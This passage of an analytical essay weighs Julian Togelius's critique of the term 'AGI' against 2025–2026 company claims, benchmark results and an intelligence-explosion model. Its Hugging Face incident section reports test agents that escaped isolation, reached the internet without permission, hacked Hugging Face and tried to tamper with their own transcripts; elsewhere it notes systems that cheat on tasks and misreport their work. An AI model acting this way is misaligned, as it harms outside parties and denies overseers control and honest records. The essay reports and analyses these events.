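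The automation rate also doesn't account for cost, which Togelius's definition includes. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so on the cheaper projects it may have cost more than the freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues measure cost separately with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle when the cheapest adequate worker, human or AI, does each project. In the invented economy above, the cost of the original 100 tasks falls from 100 to 19, so autoflation is 81%, which is the loss of value Togelius describes. The new work that people then invent is outside the bundle, so autoflation can't be used to check whether he is right about it.

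Results from one list may not carry over to another, either. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Lazy and misleading

Togelius also calls the term "AGI" lazy because it lets people avoid saying which abilities they mean and which parts of the world those abilities would affect. Fixing the economic definition would not answer this objection. The objection mostly does not apply to OpenAI's charter, which defines the term in the same sentence that uses it, but it does apply to people who repeat the term without the definition.

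Togelius calls the term "AGI" misleading partly because people understand it differently. If someone says AGI will arrive by a certain date, one listener imagines autonomous robots and another imagines a being with godlike powers, while the speaker may mean a language model that writes very good Python code. Altman had conceded much the same when he said that people would apply the term to any of OpenAI's five levels.

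Togelius also objects that the term suggests a single event, with one set of rules before it and another after. This objection doesn't apply well to Altman. In December 2024, as TIME reported, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long continuation from there to superintelligence. The objection applies better to OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, which required a specific moment when Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models. The agreement's $100 billion test was precise enough to identify that moment, but it measured profit rather than what the system could do.

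Togelius thinks that many people hear "AGI" as something that will replace them, and that a threat is a bad way to begin an honest discussion. He prefers to talk about particular abilities because AI is much better at some tasks than others. The July results on the Remote Labor Index support him. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Agents took minutes to do digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. However, the threat some people hear may be real. If a company is trying to build systems that outperform humans at most valuable work, a gentler description could mislead people more than "AGI" does.

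Togelius argues that anyone who uses "AGI" in an argument owes it to their audience to "replace it with a more precise term", and he warns that this may change the argument, often by narrowing it. He praises an essay on "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a model. Amodei avoids the term "AGI", discusses particular fields in what Togelius calls "commendable detail", and admits which fields he knows little about. The detail deserves the praise more than the new name does, since "powerful AI" on its own is at least as vague as "AGI".

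### Applying the rule to Altman's sentence

Togelius does not rewrite Altman's sentence, but his rule can be applied to it. "AGI as we have traditionally understood it" presumably refers to the charter's definition. With that definition substituted, Altman's claim is that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Read literally, that could include work on building sites and hospital wards. Altman's next sentence is about agents joining the workforce, so he may have meant only computer work, in which case the claim should be narrower.

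With Togelius's version of the definition and a date added, Altman's claim is roughly that OpenAI knows how to build a system that, given a short brief, could do 90% of the non-physical tasks that were economically important in January 2025 about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. This version is longer and much less exciting. It is also easier to dispute, because a reader can ask how well OpenAI's systems do such tasks now and why the company expects them to manage the rest.

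The rewritten sentence still has no deadline. The low scores of October 2025 don't refute it, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built yet. In the Bloomberg interview, however, Altman said AGI would probably come during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Together, the two statements make a forecast that could turn out wrong.

Altman's prediction about agents needed less clarification, because he specified a kind of system, a year and an effect on companies. The Remote Labor Index shows that in October 2025 agents could rarely complete a whole freelance project. It doesn't show whether they were changing what companies produced by doing parts of people's jobs. The paper cites evidence that models were by then close to human professionals at some common tasks, such as writing and searching the web.

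## Company claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived or is near

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in the deal with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*, he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

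Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was less guarded. He wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

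The AGI Society found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This makes their claims harder to examine than Altman's forecast, for which OpenAI's charter at least supplied a definition. Researchers who spoke to Musser disagreed widely about the same technology. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, several years before Brockman's claim, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and computing power than today's models need, a standard that would make Brockman's claim premature.

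Some economists prefer to look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which they think should reflect any explosive growth that AI is about to cause (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay more to attract savings. This is a good test of whether investors expect explosive growth, but Huang's post about AGI could be right by some definition without such growth.

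### Astra's two scores

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments, depended heavily on the test set-up. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its earlier reasoning. The environments come without instructions, so an agent has to infer the rules from the effects of its moves. A model that loses its earlier reasoning presumably has to redo much of that work.

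Both scores are useful. The standard set-up allows fair comparisons because it treats every company's models alike, and the adapter shows what the model can do with its own tools. But if the pass mark were 90%, Astra would fail on one score and pass on the other. In January 2025, Togelius had asked whether an AGI's abilities would have to come "out of the box", and how much preparation people could give it. He was not writing about Astra, but the question applies to it.

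The AGI Society also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn new environments of this kind quickly, although ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. Astra's results on other benchmarks were uneven. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

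Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that the model a company releases may lack abilities that its other models have.

Togelius does not seem to have commented directly on Brockman or Huang. *AGI's ETA*, NYU's one-sentence notice of a feature in which he appeared, reports that he calls AGI a convenient fiction. He worries less about superintelligent machines taking over than about a society that hands so much thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence". NYU posted this before Astra's release, so it was not a reply.

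### The article of November 2026 and the paper it answers

On 4 November, Togelius and five other researchers published an article about a different company claim, that AGI is near and might destroy humanity. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the expectation of AGI soon is "baseless", so any rational estimate of *p(doom)*, the probability of an AI catastrophe, should be minuscule. It also argues that the race to build AGI uses energy, much of it from fossil fuels, and could hasten irreversible climate change. Because the article is jointly authored, it is weaker evidence of Togelius's own views than the posts he wrote alone.

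Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly criticize a paper by 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe it as predicting that AI research and development will be fully automated by 2028, and that this will rapidly lead to an intelligence explosion.

The actual forecast in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. They write that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. They expect much more automation over the next few years and think people should take the possibility of full automation in that period seriously. They say only that an intelligence explosion could follow. Their argument doesn't rely on the term "AGI".

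The 2028 date comes from the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. The forecast depends heavily on the recent pace continuing. If a system could do an eight-hour task in September 2026, seven doublings at the faster pace would bring it to 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work, by June 2028. The slower pace would allow only three doublings, to 64-hour tasks, or eight working days.

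### How the feedback loop works

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that starts once AI can do all AI research. Better software gives a company more or better automated researchers, which then produce even better software. The loop is slowed because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A number called *r* expresses the balance between these two effects. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

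In their model, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. Here λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra research labour, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier estimates. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The top row of the table is their calculation, and the other two rows apply the same formula to lower values of λ.

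| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |

At the end of the top row, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the bottom row there is no explosion. The evidence does not firmly exclude the bottom row, because in two of the three AI research subfields with estimates, the 90% interval for *r* extends well below 1. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high, since they come from years when computing power was also growing fast.

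Hattiangadi and colleagues object that the paper does not rigorously specify how AI research must progress to produce an explosion. They are half right, since the paper gives a condition, *r* above 1, and a route to it. But it acknowledges that how *A* should weigh cheaper systems against more capable ones is "frustratingly" unclear, and it leaves a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. Togelius could have argued this point more strongly than the article does, since he had doubted in 2023 that intelligence is a single unbounded quantity, and *A* puts many kinds of improvement onto one scale.

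The article's second objection is that bottlenecks could arise in hardware, data, model design, training environments or some area nobody has considered. Chan and colleagues discuss several of these at length. They concede that an explosion through software alone may be impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and that they lack the data to settle this. Training runs also pose a difficulty because they can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the top row takes about two weeks. Companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or make training much faster.

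Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies this delay, the time it takes to go once around the loop. He shows that growth cannot run off towards infinity unless the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without running off to infinity, so his result does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about bottlenecks. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but it is far from certain that it will.

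The article suggests that an explosion may need conceptual breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. This is the hardest bottleneck to answer. No one can list missing ideas in advance, so no one can tell how many there are, or whether there are any.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is starting. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, adds that OpenAI's systems routinely finish tasks that would take the company's staff days.

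But AI doing more of the work does not necessarily speed up progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that systems with good benchmark scores do not always make people more productive in practice. They also write that the gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. The gains can lag partly because AI may speed up only some of the work. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before.

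Chan and colleagues report some progress on the harder part of research, which is having good ideas. In some situations, AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, although workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

Current systems still need human intervention because they sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent what they have done, or fail to finish. For example, GPT-6 cannot solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

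This evidence supports doubts about full automation by 2028, but not the article's statement that there is "no evidence" that AI systems finding their own way to AGI is even remotely likely. In May, Clark (2026) argued in *Automating AI Research*, mostly from public information, that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept below the frontier. Clark works at Anthropic and is one of Chan's co-authors, so he is not a neutral judge. Readers may find his evidence unconvincing, but he does offer some.

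### From "nobody knows how" to "vanishingly slim"

Hattiangadi and colleagues' central argument is that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because nobody knows how to build it. They ask why the machines we build should be able to build machines more intelligent than us if we can't do so ourselves. They conclude that the claim that AGI is near is "pure speculation" and that any rational estimate of *p(doom)* should be "vanishingly slim".

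The premises support uncertainty, and the article itself calls the claim "highly uncertain" a few sentences earlier, but they don't justify a tiny probability. If someone gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and thinks there is a 5% chance that it would then destroy humanity, to use invented numbers, the combined probability is one in 200. To bring that down to one in a million, they would have to lower the chance of AGI to one in 50,000, and not knowing how to build AGI can't justify so confident a figure. The question about machines building better machines is not decisive either. Developers did not know how to write a program with GPT-4's abilities by hand, but they got one by training it.

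One reply is that the burden of proof lies with the forecaster, as Togelius argued in 2023 when he asked people who predict disaster to name the abilities involved. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how likely the event is, just as a jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty. The record of failed predictions about both AI and the end of the world would be a better argument, because it is a reason to start from a low probability, though that estimate would still have to be adjusted as evidence came in.

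Togelius's own view that "AGI" has no settled meaning also creates a problem for the argument. If he is right, the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2030" has no settled probability. The authors could reply that they are only borrowing their opponents' term to answer them. They could also reply that a claim can be improbable on every reasonable reading, so nobody has to choose one. But on Agüera y Arcas's reading AGI has already arrived, so the second reply fails unless they can rule his reading out. The closest they come to a definition in this argument is "machines more intelligent than ourselves", which assumes the kind of ranking Togelius questioned in 2023.

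He could repair the argument by following his own rule and replacing the term. He might claim, for example, that AI systems will do all of a leading lab's research without people by 2030. Anthropic's figures and GPT-6's failures at debugging are both relevant to that claim. A sceptic could still give it a low probability, but "vanishingly slim" would be much harder to defend.

### The Hugging Face incident

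Part of the article concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

Hattiangadi and colleagues object to the claim that the agents "went rogue", arguing that the models lack the intentions of human agents and can't be held responsible. They call the behaviour "reward hacking", meaning performing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and note that even a robot vacuum cleaner can do that. They blame OpenAI for training the models to be persistent, removing many safeguards and leaving the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision.

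They are right about who is responsible, but the danger depends on what the agents could do, and Togelius's own method is to look at particular abilities. In 2023 he argued that writing a good essay is no evidence that a system can do something dangerous, such as spread across the internet undetected. The July incident is evidence of an ability closer to that one, because the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked real systems, whether or not they had intentions.

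In *Making AI Political*, which he wrote alone, Togelius (2025) treats loss of control as a practical question. He asks what happens if AI systems come to run important parts of society without effective human control, and suggests laws that require qualified human oversight. His proposal does not depend on AGI.

### What Togelius concedes about automated research

Three weeks before that post, Togelius published "Please, don't automate science!", about a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The panellists discussed replacing humans at every level of the scientific process, and he stood up and told them this was evil. He distinguishes "weak science automation", in which people keep important roles, from "strong science automation", which makes them redundant. He welcomes tools that make researchers more productive, and works on such methods himself. But he would rather wait longer for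 a cure for cancer than have people permanently lose the chance to do science.

Many readers will find that trade hard to accept, particularly if they or someone they love has cancer. The post is relevant to his views on AGI because he does not call strong automation impossible. When people told him it was not on the horizon, he answered that he hoped they were right and that he saw no harm in discussing it now. The post also follows his rule, since he names the thing he fears and nobody has to define general intelligence to understand it.

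By 2026, he was dealing with the weaker kind every day. In May, in *Where we're at* (2026), a message to fellow games researchers, he proposed that conferences end anonymous submission so that people would have to answer for what they submit and could not flood the reviewers. On 10 November, six days after the joint article, he posted that agents were superhuman in some senses at coding and maths. He added that people can even ask an agent to come up with the research idea, and that agents' ability to design and carry out complex research is "likely to be much better next year", and better again the year after.

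This seems to conflict with the article's remark that writing code and debugging programs is "hardly sufficient", since he describes agents that do far more. The two are compatible if he thinks that solid, boring papers on minor problems never add up to a breakthrough. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Togelius also warns of "understanding debt", which builds up when people let agents do so much that they can no longer guide the agents well. If he is right, labs that hand over more of their research to agents may lose some of the speed they gain and some of their ability to oversee the work.

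### The Riemann hypothesis

In January 2025, Togelius listed things that might count as thinking, including making a carbonara, composing a symphony, planning a vacation, being a good friend and "proving the Riemann hypothesis". The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians obtained a proof in November 2026, with help from AI.

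The proof does not refute Togelius, because he was asking which activities belong on the list, not predicting that machines would fail at any of them. Finding such a proof was an odd example of something people are good at, since no one had done it in more than 160 years. The proof also does not show that a machine can be a good friend, so it fits his view that a machine may have one ability but lack another that seems to belong with it.

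It does count against the reasoning in the joint article, because the lack of a recipe was a poor guide to whether a problem would soon be solved. In January 2025 nobody had a recipe for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who concluded that the chance of a proof by the end of 2026 was vanishingly slim would have been badly wrong. One success does not make every unsolved problem likely to be solved soon, and the P versus NP problem, which also had no known route to a solution, was still open in early December.

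The example also supports Togelius's case for making specific claims. The forecast "AI will help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026" would have been bold, and everyone could now agree that it came true. Huang and Bach could both accept the proof and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.
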